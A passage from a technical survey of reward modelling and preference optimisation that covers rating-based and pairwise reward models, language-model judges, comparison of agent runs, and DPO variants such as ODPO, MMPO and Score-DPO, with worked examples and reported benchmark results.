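The pairwise loss does not determine the constant for each prompt, but the constant need not be random. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled the responses to 378 prompts, each with four human-rated responses, and used reward models to select the top 30%. The sets selected by six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, had an average helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt but lowered the average helpfulness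 of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairs, so that model had learned something about which prompts had good responses, even though its training loss did not depend on this.

The scores also reflected a lot besides quality. On a second dataset, the average human rating hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of the responses in the second dataset. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) similarly reports that scores for single outputs shift considerably with the language of the text, while accuracy at picking the better of two outputs stays high.

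Comparisons across prompts would determine the constants, because c(x) no longer cancels when the two outputs answer different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. It also shows that, if scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, the scores of two outputs tend to differ more when the outputs answer different prompts, which should make the labels more consistent. But the rater would then have to decide, for example, whether a note to a neighbour is better than a bread recipe, and it isn't obvious what "better" means in that case.

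### Reward models fitted to ratings

The same network can learn from ratings instead. The usual loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating h, so a shift of every score for one prompt now has a cost. For n responses to one prompt with errors e_j = r_j − h_j, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

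The sum on the right measures how well the model reproduces the gaps in rating between responses. The last term compares the average score with the average rating, which pairwise comparisons don't capture.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split in a controlled experiment. They trained small models on groups of four rated responses in three ways: with the correct average ratings, with the averages shuffled between prompts, and without the last term. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model trained without the last term did, and 0.11 points higher than the model trained on shuffled averages did. But the model trained without the last term was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. A benchmark that only tests order within prompts would therefore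 give a higher score to the model that is worse at filtering data.

The gaps between predicted scores are only as accurate as the rating scale. If raters treat the step from 3 to 4 as much larger than the step from 1 to 2, even a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give the two steps the same size.

### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that returns a whole distribution of ratings. It reads the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token, and rescales them to sum to one. Training needs only preference pairs. It maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser:

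$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p(s\mid x,y_w)\sum_{t<s}p(t\mid x,y_l)$$

Suppose output A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while output B gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. A gets the higher rating with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and otherwise the two tie. Their average ratings are 7.4 and 6.6. If we kept only the most likely rating, they would tie at 7. In the paper's tests, this shortcut lowered benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it created many ties.

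Even on a bounded scale, pairs alone don't determine where an output belongs, because moving both distributions up by one point leaves the probability above unchanged, as long as neither runs past 9. To anchor the scale, the researchers labelled some responses good, normal or bad, and trained the model to place them at 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right), from 10.6% to 5.2%. Ranking accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers with known correctness but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, perhaps because the quality labels came mostly from a rough automatic process.

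The distribution may be more useful than its average. Two peaks, one at 3 and one at 8, can indicate that raters disagree about an output, while a single peak between them indicates agreement that it is mediocre. Any method that uses a single number cannot distinguish these cases. The model has a smaller advantage when used only for ranking. Replacing its loss with Bradley–Terry on the same network lowered performance by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

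### Language-model judges

A judge is a general language model with written instructions for assessing outputs. It needs no special training, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions. In the simplest version, the developer prompts the judge for a rating and uses the digit it outputs as the score.

Such ratings are often coarse. The judge that Landesberg (2026) tested in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used about 20 distinct values and gave 67% of pairs identical scores. Averaging all the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives finer scores. If the judge's provider doesn't reveal those probabilities, one can average several sampled ratings instead, but this works less well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings from each of two Claude models, and 27% of pairs still tied with one model and 36% with the other.

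Judges can also reason before scoring. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have a model write out its thoughts about one output, then ask whether the response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. They train it on pairs by setting the chance that A beats B to

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

where p_A and p_B are the two probabilities of "Yes". Values of 0.8 and 0.4 mean that A wins 67% of the time. Here the ratio carries the meaning rather than the difference. Two strong outputs at 0.99 and 0.90 come out almost even, at 52%, so the scale has little room to separate outputs near the top. The written reasoning also varies from one run to the next, and the score varies with it, which is why Feng and colleagues average over several samples in training.

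### Test suites

For code, the scorer can run the program on tests. A pass has the same meaning on every prompt, so test results are easier to compare across prompts than reward-model scores. However, a pass on an easy task is weaker evidence of a policy's ability than a pass on a hard one.

Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes gives more detail than pass or fail. If three programs pass ten, nine and two of ten tests, all-or-nothing scoring rates the last two equally. But the share counts every test equally, and the program that passes nine may fail on the one case that users care about. A difference in shares measures a difference in quality only if the tests cover what matters in sensible proportions.

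### The model's own log-likelihood

A language model already assigns a probability to every output, so its logarithm can serve as a score without any outside scorer. It can be taken in two ways, as the sum of the token log-probabilities or as their mean:

$$S_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{S_{\text{sum}}}{T}$$

The sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities can rank outputs differently. Ten tokens averaging −0.5 have a sum of −5, and twenty tokens averaging −0.3 have a sum of −6. The sum ranks the shorter output first, and the mean ranks the longer one first.

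Each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, so the sum favours short outputs. The mean can favour longer ones, because highly predictable tokens raise it. For example, if a ten-token output has a mean of −0.5, adding a stock closing phrase of ten tokens at −0.1 each lowers the sum from −5 to −6 but raises the mean to −0.3. Neither score corrects for length in a way that tracks quality.

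*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) separates the order of two outputs' scores from the gap between them. The order gives an agreement rate, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the preferred output has the higher score. When the score is the sum of token log-probabilities, a gap of 1 means that one output is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. But a single token with a probability of one in a million lowers the sum by nearly 14, so a few rare words can dominate the average gap. Under independent sampling, 738 pairs are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of pairs needed to estimate the average gap to a fixed precision grows with the square of the range of the gaps.

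In Li's tests with Qwen2.5 models on RewardBench, mean log-probability agreed with the benchmark's preferences more often in larger and instruction-tuned models. But likelihood measures how typical an output is for the model, and typical text can be wrong. DPO's implicit reward also uses log-probabilities, but it subtracts those of the reference policy, so wording that was equally probable before training adds nothing to the reward.

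### One output at a time, or two

A judge can score each output on its own or compare outputs in pairs. A group of eight needs 8 individual scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Each comparison also requires reading two outputs, which adds substantial reading when the outputs are long.

The usual argument for pairwise judgements, despite this drawback, is accuracy. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes them as more stable than absolute scores and closer to human opinion. Landesberg's results support this where single scores tie. In 3,662 pairs with tied scores and a known better answer, a pairwise judge picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the real difference was small to 94.1% when it was large.

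In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked whether single scoring or pairwise judging is easier to mislead. They used four open models as judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. In single scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 7. In pairwise judging, it saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

The researchers' first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with existing answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style. They told that model to leave the answer's facts and errors unchanged. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging and 9% with single scores.

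A further experiment used prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check, so there was no doubt about which answer was better. The judge had to assess only whether an answer followed the instructions. When both answers followed every instruction, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of single scoring held steady. Rewriting answers to sound more assertive also moved some of the weakest models well up a pairwise leaderboard.

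The formatting experiment is the more convincing of the two. On MT-Bench, the flip rate was almost identical for the three styles, between 34.9% and 35.5%, so perhaps any fluent rewrite would have flipped many of the same pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study, gives another reason to distrust close pairwise verdicts. Two small OpenAI models scored the answers in its pairs on a ten-point scale, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, neither a significant difference. When asked to compare the answers, the same models still picked winners, and they often picked differently when asked again.

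These findings can be reconciled because single scoring overlooks small differences between outputs, while pairwise judging reacts to them. Overlooking a difference is useful if it is only one of tone, but not if it is a real but minor error. A sensible compromise is to score every output on its own and compare only those that tie, showing each pair in both orders and allowing the judge to call a tie. Tripathi and colleagues' results favour single scores for tasks with explicit requirements, but the models they tested are now old, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current judges.

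### Cycles in a judge's choices

How often pairwise choices form a cycle depends heavily on the judge. Xu and colleagues found rates of 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo. Tripathi and colleagues measured inconsistent triples at 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

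*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) points to a much older measure of a judge's consistency, from the statisticians Kendall and Smith. They divide the number of triples that form a cycle by the largest number possible and subtract the result from one. Eight outputs contain 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be cycles. A judge with no cycles has a consistency of 1, while a judge that chooses at random averages 14 cycles, which gives 0.3. A low value is a sign that scores fitted to the judge's choices will mean little.

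More comparisons average away cycles that come only from random slips around one true order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such slips could explain language models' choices. Under any model with one score per option plus independent noise of the same kind, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every language model tested broke this rule more than noise could explain. A single judge can thus behave like the pooled raters in the earlier example, perhaps by giving weight to different qualities in different comparisons, and repetition does not remove the cycles this produces.

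### Long agent runs

An agent's run may contain dozens of searches, edits and tests, but it often gets a single score for success or failure. Two runs that both fail get the same score, even if one nearly solved the task. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) measured how often such ties occur across five families of benchmarks. When runs were scored only on success or failure, 74.9% of comparisons between two systems on the same task were ties. Giving credit for partial completion reduced this to 49.7%, and comparing progress over time reduced it to about 35%.

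Diaz defines three ways to compare progress. Suppose two runs both complete a task that gives partial credit along the way, and reach each level of credit at these steps:

| Credit reached | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Step 2 | Step 8 |
| 70% | Step 12 | Step 14 |
| 100% | Step 22 | Step 20 |

*Lexicographic return* compares the times at the highest level where they differ. B wins because it finished sooner. *Return-paired preference* compares arrival times at every level and weights each comparison by the credit gained at that level. A was ahead for the first 70% and B for the last 30%, so A wins by 0.4. *Interval-paired preference* compares the time taken between levels. A was faster to the first 20%, but B was faster through the other 80%, so B wins by 0.6. All three use the same log, and which to use depends on whether finishing, early progress or steady progress matters most.

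Having fewer ties is useful only if the extra distinctions are not noise. Diaz checked this by comparing runs of the same model and found no significant differences with any measure. Between different models, return-paired preference showed significant differences in 78% of pairs, against 58% for success rate. In simulated environments with a known ranking, the three preferences recovered more than 94% of the correct orderings, while success rate recovered only 13%. However, this last test favours the preferences because the weaker agents were made by adding random actions to an optimal agent, which makes them slower.

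Faster runs are also not always better, because an agent that checks its work takes longer, and partial credit may go to steps that don't lead to a solution. Return-paired preference can even rank a failed run above a successful one if the failed run got most of the way sooner. Diaz proposes these measures for evaluation, and a developer who used them as training rewards would have to deal with that case.

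### Fitting scores to scheduled comparisons

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do train agents on comparisons of whole runs, but keep the test result in charge. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, samples eight attempts at a software bug and runs the tests on each. If all eight fail, ordinary training on test results learns nothing from the group, because the scores are all the same. The method adds a small reward that separates the failures:

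1. A program shortens each failed run by removing the model's private reasoning, keeping its actions and trimming long tool output.
2. The model being trained acts as judge. It sees two failed runs and the correct patch, picks the run that made more useful progress, and labels its preference slight, clear or strong.
3. With fewer than five failures, the judge compares every pair. With more, the schedule works like a Swiss chess tournament, pairing runs with similar records while avoiding rematches. Eight runs need five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 instead of 28.
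4. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the choices into one score per run.
5. A final formula converts the scores into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15.

The fit in step 4 minimises

$$-\sum_{(i,j)}\alpha_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where i is the winner of each comparison, j is the loser, and α is 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. The second term keeps the scores finite. Without it, a run that won all its comparisons would get an ever higher score, since the fit would always improve.

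To get the rewards, the method divides the scores by their spread within the group, sets those near the average to zero, then centres and rescales the rest. A passing run gets 1 and a failing run gets at most 0.15, so a failing run never gets a higher reward than a passing one, however it is judged. A drawback of the rescaling is that the largest reward or penalty in almost every group is 0.15, whether the runs differed greatly or hardly at all. The scores also have no meaning outside their group, as with a reward model fitted to pairs.

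On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 training steps. The rate for Qwen3-32B rose from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps, a gain smaller than the variation between the baseline's evaluation runs. Results on two other benchmarks also improved in every setting. Random rewards of the same size did not help, so the ranking itself evidently contributed. Ranking the successful runs as well brought no further gain.

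The comparisons made training take about 20% longer, but the smaller model did better after 270 steps with them than after 400 steps without. The judge agreed moderately with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, and somewhat less late in training. Part of the benefit may come from the correct patch, which the judge sees and the acting agent does not.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues also tried having the judge rate a whole group of runs together, and having it grade each run separately against a checklist. Neither method clearly did better than using test results alone, but they dropped both after preliminary experiments without tuning them. Their work shows that comparisons can extract a useful signal from failed runs, but leaves open whether a well-designed single score could do the same with less computation.

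## Pairwise losses that use the size of the score difference

DPO ignores the size of the gap between two outputs' scores. Narrow gaps are common, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. Several methods use the gap, either in the loss or to choose which pairs to train on.

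### Why DPO treats a narrow win like a wide one

DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward of the pair's winner minus that of its loser. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, this weight starts at one half regardless of the difference in scores.

DPO's later updates also ignore the scores. In the neighbour notes example, A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0. Once the policy reaches a margin of 1 both between A and B and between A and C, DPO gives both pairs the same weight, 0.27, and keeps widening both margins. Yet a margin of 1 already equals the score difference between A and B, while it is only a third of the difference between A and C.

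Two pairs with the same weight can still change the model by different amounts, because the update also depends on how differently the model represents the two outputs. That difference depends on the outputs' content and wording, not their scores, so two programs that differ in one character may produce a small update even if one passes every test and the other crashes.

### An offset for the margin to clear

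Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, demand more separation from pairs with a wider gap. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,g(s_w-s_l)$$

Here s_w and s_l are the scores of the winner and the loser, g is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 0 the loss is the same as DPO's. An earlier loss, used to train Llama 2's reward models, similarly subtracted a margin that depended on how strongly a rater preferred the winner (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*).

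Amini and colleagues justify the loss with a noise model. If we add independent Gumbel noise to each output's implicit reward, the chance that the winner's noisy reward is higher than the loser's is the Bradley–Terry probability. The ODPO expression σ(m − Δ) is the chance that it is higher by more than Δ.

The weight on a pair is now σ(Δ − m). If the offset equals the score gap, the pair A and B starts with a weight of 0.73 and the pair A and C with 0.95. ODPO changes which pairs training emphasises first, but it does not limit the margin. When the margin reaches Δ, the weight is still one half, so training keeps pushing the outputs apart.

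In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the score gap. For a gap of d, the starting weight is then

$$\sigma(\log d)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

A score gap of 1 gives a pair a starting weight of 0.5, as in DPO. A gap of 3 gives 0.75 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.09. The offset is negative for any gap below 1, so this version of ODPO mostly works by giving less weight to pairs with close scores. In one experiment the model wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored negative reviews below 0.5 and positive ones above 1.5. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore started with a weight of at most one third.

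That experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews at many values of β. Amini and colleagues then identified the settings that no other setting beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. All of these settings used ODPO when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds did when there were 7,500. In a second experiment, which aimed to reduce toxic text, DPO had almost no effect with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity nearly in half. The two methods were closer with 10,000 pairs.

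The results on human ratings are weaker. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs. ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly different from 50%. The offset seems to help most when the scores are precise and pairs are scarce.

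### Labels between zero and one

Kim and colleagues instead change the labels, whose certainty lets DPO's margins grow without limit. Their method, MMPO, computes a probability from the score gap and trains the policy to match it:

$$p=\sigma\big(\gamma(s_w-s_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\log\sigma(m)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The constant γ converts points on the rating scale into log-odds. In Kim and colleagues' example of acrostic poems, a poem rated 10 gets a label of 0.95 when paired with one rated 1, but 0.7 when paired with one rated 7.

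The force on the margin is now p − σ(m), which is zero when m = γ(s_w − s_l). Beyond that point it changes sign and pulls the margin back. At γ = 1, the margin between A and B settles at 1 and the margin between A and C at 3. If the policy fits every pair, its implicit rewards equal γ times the scores, up to a constant for each prompt. That is precisely the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with γs as the reward. Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO, and doubling γ has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. (A squared loss on score differences would aim at the same margins.)

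| Method | Starting force, A and B (gap 1) | Starting force, A and C (gap 3) | Margins where the force ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap | 0.73 | 0.95 | None |
| ODPO, offset equal to the log of the gap | 0.50 | 0.75 | None |
| MMPO, γ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1 and 3 |

Kim and colleagues compared MMPO with DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with DPO, and the 2-billion version scored the same with both. The difference was much larger after training on SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit replies. DPO lowered the 7-billion model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so a narrow lead in votes is weak evidence that a reply is better, but DPO treats the reply with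 more votes as certainly better.

Two further results suggest that the finite target matters. In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's margins grew sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose. MMPO also cut the calibration error on existing human preference data from 19.8% to 9.7%. Softer labels alone do not explain this advantage, because subtracting the same constant from every label, as conservative DPO does, gave an MT-Bench score of 7.12, lower than plain DPO's.

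### Score-DPO, step by step

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Flow*, use the gap to choose pairs and put the scores themselves into the loss. They train a model to write workflows. A workflow here is a short Python program that passes a task through several calls to a language model, for example one call to write a solution and another to review it. Their system, ScoreFlow, repeats the following steps for three rounds:

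1. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, writes eight workflows for each task, replacing any that crash or run too long.
2. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, executes the workflows.
3. Each workflow gets a score from 0 to 1. On maths and code this is the share of three runs that solve the task. On question answering it is the F1 score, which measures the overlap with the correct answer.
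4. Any two workflows for the same task with different scores form a pair, so a task yields up to 28 pairs.
5. Training draws pairs with probability proportional to (s_w − s_l)³, usually 2,000 of them per round.
6. The generator trains on these pairs with a modified DPO loss called Score-DPO.

With r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Score-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(w,l)\sim P^*}\log\sigma\Big(f(s_w)\,\hat r_w-\big(1-f(s_l)\big)\,\hat r_l\Big)$$

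P* is the weighted sampling of step 5, and f is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. In the experiments, f(s) = s.

Cubing the score difference makes the sampling uneven. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512, and a pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.1³ = 0.001, so training draws the first pair 512 times as often as the second.

Wang and colleagues adopted the weighting because the scores are noisy. If two workflows each solve a task half the time, their scores over three runs differ 69% of the time, and plain DPO then trains on a preference between two equally good workflows. But the scores differ by a full point only 3% of the time. The most common gap is one third, which gets only 1/27 of the weight of a full point.

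The multipliers make the loss depend on the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the winner's multiplier is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.2, so training on the pair mostly raises the winner's probability. For scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.9, so training mostly lowers the loser's probability. Plain DPO weights the winner and loser equally in both cases, even when the loser is a good output.

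### The multipliers and the partition function

This has a cost in theory. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an output's implicit reward is its reward minus β log Z(x). Write a for f(s_w) and b for 1 − f(s_l), and put the optimum into the new loss:

$$a\,\hat r_w-b\,\hat r_l=a\,r_w-b\,r_l-(a-b)\,\beta\log Z(x)$$

In DPO, a and b are both 1, so the last term disappears. In Score-DPO it disappears only if f(s_w) = 1 − f(s_l), which for f(s) = s means that the two scores add up to 1. The pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfies this, but the pair with 0.6 and 0.5 leaves −0.1 β log Z(x), which is intractable. The expression inside σ is then no longer a difference of rewards, so the loss is not a Bradley–Terry likelihood and its minimum is not exactly the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

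Even when Z(x) cancels, the scale of the rewards changes from pair to pair. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply the reward difference by 0.9, while scores of 0.6 and 0.4 multiply it by 0.6.

The mismatch also changes how the policy moves, so Score-DPO is best seen as a heuristic that borrows DPO's form. If both implicit rewards rise by the same amount, DPO's loss stays the same, but Score-DPO's loss falls if the two scores sum to more than 1 and rises if they sum to less. Two good workflows can therefore gain probability together at the expense of other outputs, which seems reasonable, but two poor workflows can also lose probability together, including the better one.

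### What the theorem adds

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about the influence of a single output z on training. They define it as the derivative of the objective (the negative of the loss) with respect to z's implicit reward, counting every pair that contains z. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$I(z)=\mathbb{E}_{(w,l)}\Big[(s_w-s_l)^3\,\sigma\big(b\,\hat r_l-a\,\hat r_w\big)\,\big(a\,\mathbf{1}[w=z]-b\,\mathbf{1}[l=z]\big)\Big]$$

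A positive influence raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. The theorem states that I(z) strictly increases with the score of z as long as

$$-\frac{1}{1-f(s_z)}\;\le\;\hat r_z\;\le\;\frac{1}{f(s_z)}$$

The condition is needed because a higher score has two opposing effects. It increases the multiplier on z, but it can also make the pair look better separated, which shrinks the σ factor. The second effect could outweigh the first if the implicit reward were already large. Both limits have an absolute value of at least 1, so an implicit reward between −1 and 1 always meets the condition. Before training converged, this held for 99.8% of samples on MATH, 91.2% on MBPP and 82.2% on DROP, an average of about 91%.

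Plain DPO nearly has the same property when it trains on all pairs, because an output with a higher score wins more of them. Suppose three workflows score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. At the start of training, DPO's net influences on them are 1, 0 and −1. Score-DPO's are 1, −0.19 and −0.44, rescaled so that the first is 1. The order is the same, but Score-DPO's influences on the two weaker workflows are closer together, in line with their scores. The theorem compares scores at a fixed implicit reward and does not establish how good the final policy will be.

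### How much Score-DPO improves results

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training the generator inside the same system. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to copy the winners, sampled with the same preference for wide gaps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used a reward model fitted to the pairs. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three evaluations.

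| Benchmark | Task | SFT | PPO | DPO | Score-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Question answering | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| DROP | Question answering | 82.3 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| HumanEval | Code | 93.4 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| MBPP | Code | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| GSM8K | Maths | 89.8 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| MATH | Maths | 54.8 | 55.2 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

Score-DPO is ahead of DPO on five benchmarks and level on HumanEval. Its average is 85.3%, compared with 83.2% for DPO.

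The abstract reports a larger figure, an 8.2% improvement over existing baselines. This is ScoreFlow's lead, in percentage points, over the average of eight other systems, most of which use a fixed, hand-written workflow. The best of them, AFlow, searches for workflows automatically and averages 80.6%, 4.7 points below ScoreFlow. ScoreFlow with plain DPO would already lead AFlow by 2.6 points, so less than half of the 4.7-point lead comes from the new loss and sampling.

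The reported ablation varies only the exponent in the sampling weight. On MATH, an exponent of 2 gave 61.4%, the default of 3 gave 64.4%, and an exponent of 100 gave 59.2%, which is below plain DPO. MBPP showed the same pattern, but on DROP even an exponent of 100 beat DPO. Scores are multiples of one third, so an exponent of 100 leaves almost only pairs in which one workflow solved the task every time and the other never did. Some emphasis on wide gaps clearly helped, but these runs can't show whether the multipliers contributed anything.

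### Are wide margins better training pairs?

A preference label is usually more reliable when the score gap is wider. To measure the effect on training, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates were highest after training on the pairs with the widest gaps and lowest after training on those with the narrowest.

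One suspected cause is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both outputs in a pair and raises the probability of a third. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. Pairs of similar outputs seem especially prone to this, and outputs with similar scores are often similar in other ways.

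Removing the pairs with the smallest score differences sometimes helps. When Kim and colleagues dropped the narrowest 43% of the SHP pairs, DPO's MT-Bench score rose from 6.49 to 7.08. On UltraFeedback, every filter they tried lowered DPO's score. Even the mildest, which removed only tied pairs (6% of the data), lowered it from 7.40 to 6.93. Tied pairs contain no information about which output is better, so this drop probably has more to do with variation between training runs. If so, MMPO's lead of 0.13 points on the same data is not strong evidence that MMPO is better.

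Tsai and colleagues found that filtering pairs more strictly made little difference to Direct Nash Optimization, a method related to the self-play methods described earlier. In theory, the method uses soft labels, as MMPO does, but with win rates in place of scores. The practical version keeps only pairs with a wide score gap, for which a label of 1 is assumed to be a fair approximation, and then runs DPO. Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 6 cut the training data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, or about 1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not test unfiltered data, and a limit on training steps may have left part of the largest set unused.

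A wide gap also does not guarantee that the label is correct. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected output at least as high as the chosen one. A pair with a wide gap under one scorer can therefore have a reversed gap under another.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths question for which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the model about to be trained already preferred the right answer by a margin of 5.5. A filter that favours wide gaps would keep this pair, and every loss in this section would give it extra weight.

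Their paper starts from a conflict between two selection rules. One keeps pairs with a large score gap. The other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, since the policy cannot yet tell those outputs apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues combine the two:

$$M_{\mathrm{AP}}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big|$$

A high value means that the difference is large according to the scorer but small according to the policy. The mislabelled maths pair has a value of 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the rule tends to leave it out.

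They selected the top 40% of pairs by this rule and trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting by score gap alone also beat random selection, but by less. So a wide gap is useful for choosing pairs, and more useful when we also know what the policy has already learned. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a pair's value depends on the model and the training setup.

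The absolute values in the formula give a low rating to any pair on which the policy and the scorer differ greatly, whichever is correct. When the scorer is correct, the policy has the most to learn from these pairs, so the rule suits a noisy reward model better than a reliable test suite.

Narrow pairs can also be used without DPO. Pang and colleagues first train with DPO on the wide pairs, then use supervised fine-tuning on the winners of pairs less than half a point apart. This outperformed DPO on three chat benchmarks. Because the second stage never uses the losers, the gain shows that the winners were good examples to copy, but it provides little evidence about the value of narrow comparisons.

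Chen and colleagues keep the comparison, but their "low-margin" pairs are those whose two outputs have similar log-probabilities under the reference policy, whatever their scores. Dropping these pairs from DPO barely changed the results for four models. For the dropped pairs, the researchers instead made small random changes to the model's last layer, checked which ones raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, and moved the weights in that direction. AlpacaEval win rates were 1 to 3 points higher than with DPO on all the pairs, but one of the four models fell from 14.4% to 10.5% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

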